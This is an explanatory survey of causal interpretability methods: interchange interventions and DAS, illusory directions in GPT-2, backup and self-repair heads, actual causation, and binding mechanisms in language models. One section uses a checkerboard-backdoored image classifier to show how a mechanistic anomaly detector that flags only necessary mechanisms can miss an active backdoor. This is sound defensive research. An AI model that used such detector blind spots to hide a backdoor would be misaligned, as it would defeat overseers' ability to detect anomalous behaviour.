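h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The network returns its input x, which travels through h₃. Unit h₁ also holds x, but it is "disconnected", so it doesn't affect the output. Unit h₂ is "dormant", meaning that it is 0 on every input, though any other value would change the output. Here are the results of copying different parts from the run on source input 5 into the run on base input 1.

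| Part copied | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the base and source differ by 4 in h₁ and have the same h₂. Copying along the halfway direction splits this difference equally between the two units, so each rises by 2. h₂ has a weight of 2 in the output, so the output rises by 4. The intervention uses a difference in h₁ to change the output through h₂, although neither unit carries the input to the output in an ordinary run.

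The same construction can lead us to identify the wrong mechanism. Suppose a network adds Y and Z first and returns X + (Y + Z) + 2c, where c is a unit that is always 0. Another unit, d, holds X + Y, but no later layer reads it. For the base input 1, 2, 3, d is 3, and for the source input 4, 6, 9, it is 10. Copying the source's value along the direction halfway between d and c raises c to 3.5 and the output from 6 to 13, which matches the prediction of the candidate "X and Y first". That candidate passes on all million pairs, using one dimension and an ordinary rotation, although the network never uses X + Y.

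### The evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in the Mary-and-John task. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name first appears, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes little as a whole. It has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on later layers.

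The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the signal in this hidden state and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage of the model's normal preference for the right name over the wrong one that each intervention removed. A value above 100 percent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Part copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
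| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "ignored part" is whatever three of the name-picking heads can't read. Removing it makes little difference there, but most of the effect in the MLP depends on activity that later layers ignore. Copying the whole MLP state even makes the model slightly more confident of the right name.

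Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so what the MLP had learned can hardly explain the effect. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. They advise searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers add at a token position has to pass through it.

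### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group, which includes the inventors of DAS, thinks these directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. Natural states also vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so even a faithful direction will usually have a part that has no effect on them.

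To show this, they apply the removal test to h₃, the unit that carries the input in the tiny network. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse, but in this network it removes the loss, and the output is 5. The remainder of the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the removal test works. The drop from 46.7 to 13.5 percent in GPT-2, however, isn't an effect of shortening and still needs an explanation.

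One possible explanation is that the MLP contains two variables whose effects cancel. In the tiny network, copying along h₁ + h₂ raises the output by 4, and copying along h₁ − h₂ lowers it by 4. On real inputs the two variables change together, so each effect appears only when an intervention changes one variable alone. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the network as computing x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues accept that this reading is possible and that rotating the tiny network's hidden units would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. They find the reading implausible for GPT-2, because such exact cancellation would have to occur in many MLPs.

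Wu and colleagues also think the experimental evidence is weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a null result. They point out that a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer.

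A second experiment made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may fit only that pair and may amount to the trivial model "return the source's answer". This criticism is fair but doesn't apply to the Mary-and-John experiment, which tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

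The two groups agree on the basic measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. The two groups disagree about what a convincing success in the MLP would mean, since Wu and colleagues would see it as evidence of hidden causal structure. We don't need to settle this disagreement to label the mechanism. Whether the pathway is dormant or cancels itself out, it makes no net contribution to the ordinary run, so it can't have produced the output.

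### How often does this happen?

*Whose Effect Is It?* compared DAS directions with whole-state copies at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 4,300 of them, the DAS direction raised the preference for the source's answer even though copying the whole state, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. The median effect of the DAS direction at these places was 4 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input, but one in ten exceeded 43 percent.

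Much of the effect came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make later layers attend more strongly to the patched position than a whole-state copy would. When the study held all later attention weights at their base-run values, the total effect at the 4,300 places fell by 75 percent. Across all the places tested, whole-state copies kept 90 percent of their effect under the same restriction.

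When the study trained directions to match the effect of the whole-state copy instead of to produce the source's answer, their effects were close to the copy's, so the excess over the copy comes largely from the training objective.

### When is an unnatural state harmful?

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions push a network from its natural states. The first was Boundless DAS, and the second added the average difference between two classes of input. The third replaced a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. All three interventions produced larger distances than the baseline, a comparison of natural states with other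 natural states, though the researchers stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

A change v to the activations is harmless to a later computation ψ (psi) if

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h)

for every relevant state h. Suppose a variable affects the output only through its sign. Copying a 2 over a 5 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Whether this matters depends on the claim. The change is harmless to a claim about the output, but perhaps not to a claim about a layer in between, where the 2 and the 5 may still have different effects.

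Grant and colleagues also constructed a harmful case. A network has two natural states for class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two for class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network answers A if any of them is active. Natural A states activate either the first or the second unit, and natural B states activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state changes the answer to A in both cases.

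The two successes have different causes. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the intervention activates the first unit, which is also active on a natural A state. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it activates only the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural states. Anyone who looked only at the answers would attribute both successes to the same mechanism.

An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the example adds a separate context value. The intervention leaves the answer at A when this value is 0.5, but produces a third answer, C, when it is 0.9. No natural state would give C at that value. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They recommend testing interventions in several contexts, although nobody can test every context.

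### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

Their remedy is an extra term in the DAS training loss, the counterfactual latent loss. For each intervention, the experimenter finds natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the intervention should produce. With the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 6, 9, X + Y should become 10 and Z should stay at 3. The nine inputs that fit include 4, 6, 3 and 5, 5, 3. The average of their states is the target h_t, and the extra term is

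½‖h_new − h_t‖² − ½cos(h_new, h_t),

where h_new is the patched state and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A weight sets how much this term counts against the usual DAS loss.

In a rerun of the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, small weights on the added loss term reduced the distance from natural states without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues also tried a modified term on a small network with ten classes. They applied it only to the dimensions that carried the variables and left out the usual loss. The earth mover's distance along those dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 percent. The resulting alignments also worked better on groups of classes they hadn't been trained on.

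But the average of natural states is not always a good target. In the example with classes A and B, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). It activates none of the three units, so the network would not classify it as A. Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and say they have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

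### Checking the evidence for one input

To label the input 1, 2, 3, an experimenter must decide which of perhaps a few hundred patched runs are evidence about the ordinary run. For each one, the experimenter can measure how far the patched state is from natural states with the intended values, and compare this with the distances between those natural states. If "X and Y first" succeeds only when the patched state is far from all those natural states, the input should stay unlabelled. Failures in such distant states are also weak evidence, because the patch may have broken a mechanism that normally works.

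Total distance can miss a small but important change among thousands of activations, and can be large for harmless reasons. It therefore helps to look separately at the units and directions that affect later layers. In the network with the unused sum, c is 0 on all 1,000 inputs, so a value of 3.5 after an intervention is clearly abnormal.

Another check is whether different sources give the same answer. Ninety inputs have X + Y = 10, and copying from any of them should have the same effect on 1, 2, 3. If a hidden pathway responds to only some of the patched states, the answers will vary. But this check can't detect a pathway that responds consistently, such as the one through c, which gives the predicted answer for every source.

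Copying whole states exposes that pathway. If the experimenter copies d and c together, c stays at 0 and the output stays at 6. The comparison works here because the two units together contribute nothing to the answer. It is less useful when the copied units carry the whole computation. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, copying all three hidden units gives 5, as does copying along the misleading direction. In GPT-2, copying along their residual-stream direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state, although several other tests suggested that the direction was faithful.

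*Whose Effect Is It?* recommends not treating a learned direction's effect as evidence that the network uses a place if copying the whole state there has no effect. The absence of a whole-state effect doesn't establish that the network leaves that place unused, however, because two contributions can cancel or a backup mechanism can compensate for the change.

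## What is the right label when a second mechanism would have given the same output?

When copying a mechanism's state from another input leaves the output unchanged, the mechanism may have had no effect, or another may have produced the same output in its place. Suppose a network has two mechanisms, A and B, either of which can produce the right output alone. If both run on an input, the output is overdetermined. If B runs only when A stops working, B is a backup, and A alone produced the output in the ordinary run. These cases need different labels, but changing only A leaves the output unchanged in both.

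Here is a small network for each case. The input X is 0 or 1, and the output should equal X.

- Overdetermined: A = X, B = X, and the output is A OR B.
- Backup: A = X, B = X AND NOT A, and the output is A OR B.

| Change to the run on input 1 | Overdetermined: A, B, output | Backup: A, B, output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| A copied from input 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| B copied from input 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
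| A and B copied from input 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A copied from input 0, B held | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Copying either mechanism alone never changes the output, so both look irrelevant. Copying them together changes it to 0, which shows that at least one of them matters. To tell the overdetermined network from the backup network, the experimenter copies A and holds B at the value it had in the ordinary run on input 1. The output stays the same in the overdetermined network, where that value is 1, and changes in the backup network, where it is 0.

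The obvious candidate algorithms do badly on both networks. "Output follows A" predicts that copying A from input 0 will change the output to 0, but it doesn't. Its IIA over the four ordered pairs of inputs is 75 percent in both networks. "Output follows B" scores 75 percent on the overdetermined network and 50 percent on the backup network.

The algorithm "A or B", in which both variables copy the input, passes every test on the overdetermined network. It also passes on the backup network if we copy only A, or copy A and B together from one source. It fails there when we copy B alone from input 1 into the run on input 0, because B is 0 on both inputs, so the copy changes nothing. Even where "A or B" is correct, we can't tell from it which mechanism produced the output on a particular input.

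*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the overdetermined network to show a related problem with circuits. If we set everything outside the circuit to 0, A alone, B alone, and A with B all reproduce the output. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves a tie between A and B, which we can break only by treating the two differently. Setting A to 1 on input 0 rules out the circuit with B alone, and the same test on B rules out the one with A alone. In this example we know which two nodes to change, but the paper describes finding them in a large network as an open problem.

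Redundancy can look different when the output is a number. Suppose an adding network computes the sum in both orders and returns the larger total. On 2, 3, 4, both totals are 9. If we copy X + Y from 4, 5, 1, one total rises to 13 and the network returns 13, as "X and Y first" predicts. If we copy it from 1, 1, 1, that total falls to 6, but the other is still 9, so the network returns 9. Over all one million pairs of inputs, each order of addition has an IIA of about 53 percent. Sorting the results by whether the copy raised or lowered the sum would reveal the redundancy, which isn't visible in the average.

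### What was the actual cause?

Theories of actual causation deal with the same problem for events in general. They ask what caused one particular event, such as a fire last week, rather than what tends to cause fires. Under the usual legal test, known as "but for", A caused the event if the event would not have happened without A. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal methods in interpretability rely on this kind of test and will therefore systematically miss a cause when another would have produced the same effect.

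*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although it plainly broke the bottle. The backup network has the same structure, where A corresponds to Suzy's hit and B to Billy's.

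Halpern's definition allows us to hold other variables at their actual values during the test. The event A = a is a cause of the output if it meets three conditions:

1. A = a and the output both actually occurred.
2. There is another value a′ for A, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that setting A to a′ and holding W at w prevents the output.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions.

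In the backup network, we hold B at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0. The output becomes 0, so A = 1 was a cause. B = 1 can't have been a cause because B was 0.

In the overdetermined network, holding B at 1 preserves the output whatever the value of A, so A = 1 alone is not a cause, and neither is B = 1. Changing both prevents the output, so the cause is the pair "A = 1 and B = 1", and each mechanism is part of it. The same holds for a forest fire when lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough. Halpern and Judea Pearl's original definition, from 2001, also allows variables to be held at values they didn't actually have. It counts each mechanism as a cause on its own, because A becomes necessary once we set B to 0.

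The wording of the modified definition is easy to misread. If the output needs both A and B, each passes the but-for test and is a separate cause. If each is sufficient on its own, A and B are two parts of one joint cause. A mechanism label should therefore specify "A and B, each sufficient" or "A and B, both needed".

One known difficulty with these definitions is that the answer depends on which variables the causal model includes. If it includes who threw a rock but not whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy and Billy play identical roles. Similarly, an experimenter who records that B's input was present, but not whether B was active, can't tell backup from overdetermination.

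The definitions have also changed several times to deal with counterexamples. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that a model's equations don't determine what caused what, and added a theory of what normally happens. By 2015 he thought such additions were not always satisfactory. He also wrote that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

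Tracing causes one step at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, yet it would be strange to say that the boulder caused his survival. Similarly, disabling A in the backup network activates B, which produces the output, but disabling A isn't why the output is 1.

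We can label a mechanism before philosophers agree on a definition of "cause". Copying A while holding B fixed is an experiment with a definite result, and we can report that result whether or not "cause" is the best word for it.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a well-known backup mechanism in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. Eight others, called backup name movers, contribute more to writing the name when the name movers are removed.

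Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how disabling heads changed the margin, which is the right name's raw output score minus the wrong name's. Disabling the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

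They also ran the holding test. With the name movers disabled, holding the backup heads at their ordinary outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The name movers therefore mattered about three times as much as the first experiment suggested. However, the margin was still about 1.7, so other parts of the network must also have supported the right name. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the ordinary run.

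Gong and colleagues propose a way to find backups without knowing them in advance. Their method measures how much disabling a head changes the output, first with the name movers present and then with them disabled, and ranks heads by the increase. They prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if one examines each component only in the intact model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

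Evidence from other tasks was weaker. The ranking agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Other early studies found compensation outside this circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to compensate, so a component's direct contribution to the output was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the outputs of individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, then examined the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Other parts of the model compensated for many heads in the later layers, but usually not completely.

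### Compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, repeated the Mary-and-John test on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They disabled enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 from the margin, which was normally 4 to 5. They then compared the actual drop in the margin with the drop when other heads could not respond. Some of these other heads were backup heads, and others were copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. These are the results for four of the models, averaged over 2,000 new prompts.

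| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, others free | Loss, backup heads held | Loss, backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, disabling the retrieval heads slightly improved the answer, so this simple intervention would suggest that they don't help. Holding the other heads fixed recovers almost the whole effect. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the simple intervention alone shows about two thirds of the effect. Gupta and colleagues found the same overall trend in another model family, OPT.

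Repair shrinks as models get larger on this task, but the Pythia models are small by current standards and the prompts follow fixed templates, so the trend does not guarantee that single interventions are reliable in today's largest models. Holding heads is also an imperfect correction. In the three largest models tested, holding both groups produced a loss greater than the contribution removed, because held heads also affect later parts of the model.

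Much of the compensation in the small models did not come from a second mechanism that supplied the answer. Suppose A adds 3 to the right name's margin and a suppression head subtracts 1. If disabling A also stops the suppression, the margin falls from 2 to 0 instead of to −1. The change in the suppression head made the drop smaller, but the head never produced the right answer, so it doesn't belong in the label.

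Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already there. They tested Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and moved the core neurons gradually from their values on one statement to their values on the other. They described another unit's contribution to the verdict as

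E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 halfway and −1 after a full swap. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the core signal weakens. A mechanism that switches on only after a failure should instead stay flat at first and then rise.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. They studied one task and measured the verdict at a single token. However, seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's Mary-and-John circuit also followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

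This fits the measurements by Gong and colleagues better than the word "dormant" does. The backup heads in GPT-2 already contributed to the right name, and they contributed more as the experimenters disabled more name movers. A unit can have a negative slope and still contribute positively in the ordinary run, so the slope alone doesn't determine the label. We also need to know what the unit contributed before any intervention, and whether that would have been enough to produce the output.

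### Can a coarser variable absorb the redundancy?

One answer is to treat A and B as a single variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that causal abstraction can handle overdetermination this way. In both small networks, aligning A and B together with one variable C gives an IIA of 100 percent, and every input gets the label "output follows C".

Merging mechanisms A and B is right if they do the same thing, such as each storing a copy of X + Y. It works less well when they differ. In the adding network that returns the larger total, one route computes X + Y and the other computes Y + Z. The routes share only the final total, so the merged algorithm is the trivial model, "All at once". It passes because it no longer contains the distinction we wanted to label.

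The loss is most serious when one mechanism is anomalous. In the image classifier with a checkerboard backdoor, A detects an airplane and B detects the checkerboard. Either one makes the classifier output "airplane".

| Image | A | B | Merged variable | Separate label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Frog with checkerboard | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Airplane with checkerboard | 1 | 1 | 1 | A and B, each sufficient |

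The merged label is the same for all three images, so it is useless for mechanistic anomaly detection. On the third image, disabling only the backdoor would not change the answer. A detector that flags only necessary mechanisms would therefore miss the backdoor, even though it was active and would have produced the answer by itself.

If the backdoor acted only as a backup, the third image would get the label A. The detector should then not flag this output, because the ordinary mechanism produced it. Someone auditing the whole network would still want to know that it contains a backdoor, but the label covers only what produced this output.

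### Labels that contain several mechanisms

A mechanism label should therefore be allowed to contain a set, as in "A and B, each sufficient", which is a finding about the run. It needs different notation from "A or B, undecided", which means that no available test separates the two candidates. If both were written the same way, readers couldn't tell a backdoor that ran from one that might have run.

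To find the set for a base input b, choose a source s and list the mechanisms under consideration. First copy all of them from s and check that the output changes. Then repeat this once for each mechanism i, holding i at its ordinary value and copying the rest. The label is

L(b) = { i : N(b, all except i ← s) = N(b) },

where N(b) is the network's ordinary output and N(b, all except i ← s) is its output with only mechanism i held. In the overdetermined network, the output survives whether we hold A or B, so the label contains both. In the backup network, it survives when we hold A at 1 but not when we hold B at 0, so the label is A.

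With k mechanisms, this takes k + 1 interventions per source. It finds every mechanism that is sufficient alone, but not combinations that are sufficient only together. If the output needs either A and B together or C and D together, no single mechanism preserves it, and the set is empty. To find such combinations, we have to copy every nonempty subset while holding the rest, which takes 2ᵏ − 1 interventions. To learn which mechanisms would act as backups, we must also test every choice of which uncopied mechanisms to hold and which to let respond freely. That raises the number to 3ᵏ − 2ᵏ.

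| Mechanisms | Each held alone | Every subset, others held | Every subset, others held or free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 211 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 | 58,025 |
| 34 | 35 | 17 billion | 17 quadrillion |

These numbers are for one base and one source, so testing 100 sources multiplies them by 100. The last row is realistic because Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90 percent of the positive backup response in the largest Pythia model, though only one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Grouping heads that do the same job can reduce the number of mechanisms, as long as no group mixes an ordinary mechanism with a suspicious one.

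The ranking by Gong and colleagues can shorten the list before the joint tests. It needs two measurements per head and two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 heads outside the name movers in GPT-2 small. But it averages over prompts, so it could miss a backup that acts on only a few inputs, which may be the ones an anomaly detector is meant to find.

If the output stays the same when the experimenter replaces the values of every listed mechanism with values from source inputs that have a different answer, something outside the list is sufficient to produce it. The input should then stay unlabelled until someone finds that mechanism. The procedure also assumes that the output either stays the same or changes, with nothing in between. When several heads each add a little to a score, as in GPT-2, holding one of them at its original value may preserve the answer but not its margin, and a list of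 sufficient mechanisms doesn't show how much each contributed.

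## What is the right label when several mechanisms contribute to one output?

If several mechanisms each raise the score of the same answer, a label must name them and state how much each one contributes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated these contributions in language models answering questions about a list. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model must connect each person with the right food, which researchers call binding, and then retrieve Ann.

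### Three ways to find an entry in a list

Suppose the question is "What does Ann love?" By the end of the prompt, the model could have stored any of three things:

- Positional mechanism: the number of Ann's group. She is in the second group, so the model returns the food in the second group.
- Lexical mechanism: the word "Ann". The model returns the food it has connected with her.
- Reflexive mechanism: a pointer to the answer. The pointer leads to "pie", but the model still has to fetch the word from the list.

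A model might need the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who loves pie?" Attention only reaches earlier tokens, so when the model processes "Ann" it can't yet connect her with "pie", and a later search for the person connected with "pie" would fail. When it processes "pie", however, it can store a pointer back to "Ann", then use that pointer to answer the question.

On an ordinary input all three mechanisms give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built separating pairs. This is their four-person example.

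| Group | Base input | Source input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The experimenters copy the whole residual stream at the last token from the source run into the base run. The model still has the base input's list, so its answer shows which stored item it used. "Jam" indicates the positional mechanism, because the source question was about the second group. "Ale" indicates the lexical mechanism, because Ann loves ale in the base. "Pie" indicates the reflexive mechanism. "Tea" means the patch had no effect.

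"Pie" is also the source's answer, so a patch that carried the answer itself would have the same effect as one that carried a pointer. To distinguish the two, the experimenters replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which does not occur in the base. If the patch carried the answer, the model should output "cod". In gemma-2-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, patching at the chosen layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did, which shows that the model can output words missing from the list. The state at the chosen layer therefore holds a pointer, which has no target when the word is absent.

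### Lists with 20 groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two of the ten tasks, and two models on all ten. With 20 groups in the list, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the behaviour for groups in the middle. Answers that matched none of the three predictions tended to come from groups near the copied position, as if the position information were only approximate.

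The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, supplied more of the answers in the middle. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first. In groups of three words, both contributed when the answer was the middle word.

The number of groups mattered more than the length of the text. When the experimenters padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those without padding. But much more filler, up to 10,000 tokens, weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise.

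### A weighted sum of three mechanisms

These results led to a formula for the score Yᵢ of the answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to (2, 1 and 3 in the example). N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also gives some support to neighbouring groups. The curve's width σ depends on i_P. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support a single group, by an amount that depends on the group's place in the list. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Earlier combined causal models switched on one candidate per input, whereas this one keeps all three active.

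To fit the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the model's probabilities within each combination. They used 70 percent of the combinations for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing. They measured the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 if two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. These are the results for gemma-2-2b-it on questions about musicians, genres and instruments.

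| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

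The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for exact position and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Exact position is a weak baseline because it puts all its probability on one group, so it scores badly whenever the model spreads its answers. Blurred position alone averages 0.76, and adding the other two mechanisms still improves the score substantially. Removing either of those two lowers the score most where the interventions had shown that mechanism to be strongest.

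### From a winner to a set of weights

The label for an input now becomes a set of weights. Suppose the positional mechanism adds 1 point to the group it points to, 0.5 to each neighbour and nothing to the rest. The lexical mechanism adds 1.5 points and the reflexive one 0.5. In the ordinary run on the base input, all three support "tea", which gets 3 points. Each mechanism alone would also have put "tea" first, but the label "each sufficient" would not show that the lexical mechanism contributed three times as much as the reflexive one.

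After the patch, the same weights give these results.

| Answer | Position | Lexical | Reflexive | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 53% |
| jam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| pie | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| tea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

"Ale" wins, so a contest between the candidates would label this run "lexical". The lexical mechanism would win whenever the three mechanisms point to different groups, even though it supplies only half of the 3 points in the ordinary run. The share of contests a mechanism wins therefore does not measure its weight.

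The real weights depend on the input, including where the group is in the list and where the answer is in the group. Also, w_pos isn't directly comparable with the other two weights, because the contribution of position also depends on the height of a bell curve, which is about 0.4/σ at its centre. The curve is wider in the middle of the list, so position adds less there even though w_pos is the same everywhere.

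### When contributions don't add up

The formula adds the three contributions, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the mechanisms also boost and suppress one another. When the lexical mechanism points close to the positional one, the lexical contribution grows and the positional contribution shrinks. When the lexical mechanism points close to the reflexive one, the lexical contribution shrinks. These interactions could matter a great deal in an ordinary run, where all three mechanisms point to the same group. Only 20 of the 8,000 combinations have all three pointing to the same group, so an average similarity of 0.95 is weak evidence of how well the formula divides the credit in those cases.

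When mechanisms interact, each one's share of the effect depends on how we measure it. Suppose mechanism A alone raises the answer's score by 3, B alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 4. If we measure each mechanism alone, A's share is 3/5, or 60 percent. If we start with both and remove one, the score falls by 2 without A and by 1 without B, so A's share is 2/3, or about 67 percent. We can avoid this ambiguity by including the interaction in the label, which would then list 3 for A, 2 for B and −1 for their overlap.

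The fitted targets are also averages over many inputs. If the average is 60 percent for "ale" and 40 percent for "jam", the model may have produced that split in each of the 150 runs, or it may have given "ale" 100 percent in 90 runs and "jam" 100 percent in the other 60. The first case supports a mixed label for every input. In the second, different mechanisms dominated on different inputs. To label one input, an experimenter would have to patch it from many sources and compare the formula with the probabilities from the individual runs.

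### The mixture varies between models

All nine models in the original study use rotary position encoding (RoPE) in every layer to represent word order inside attention. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) extended the test to 29 tasks and 22 models, some of which vary the encoding between layers. Of the answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the share that matched the positional one ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5 72B to 22 percent in Gemma-4 2B. The positional mechanism was the most common in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and in none of the other nine.

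The models in this comparison differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three designs of a 665-million-parameter model trained with the same settings. Limiting some layers to nearby text did not reduce the use of position. When the remaining layers, which see the whole text, also had no position encoding, the ratio of positional to other matching answers fell from 0.30 to 0.14. These figures count winning answers, so they are not weights in the formula's sense, but they show that an experimenter can't use a mixture measured in one model to label another model's outputs.

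### A recalled fact against a statement in the prompt

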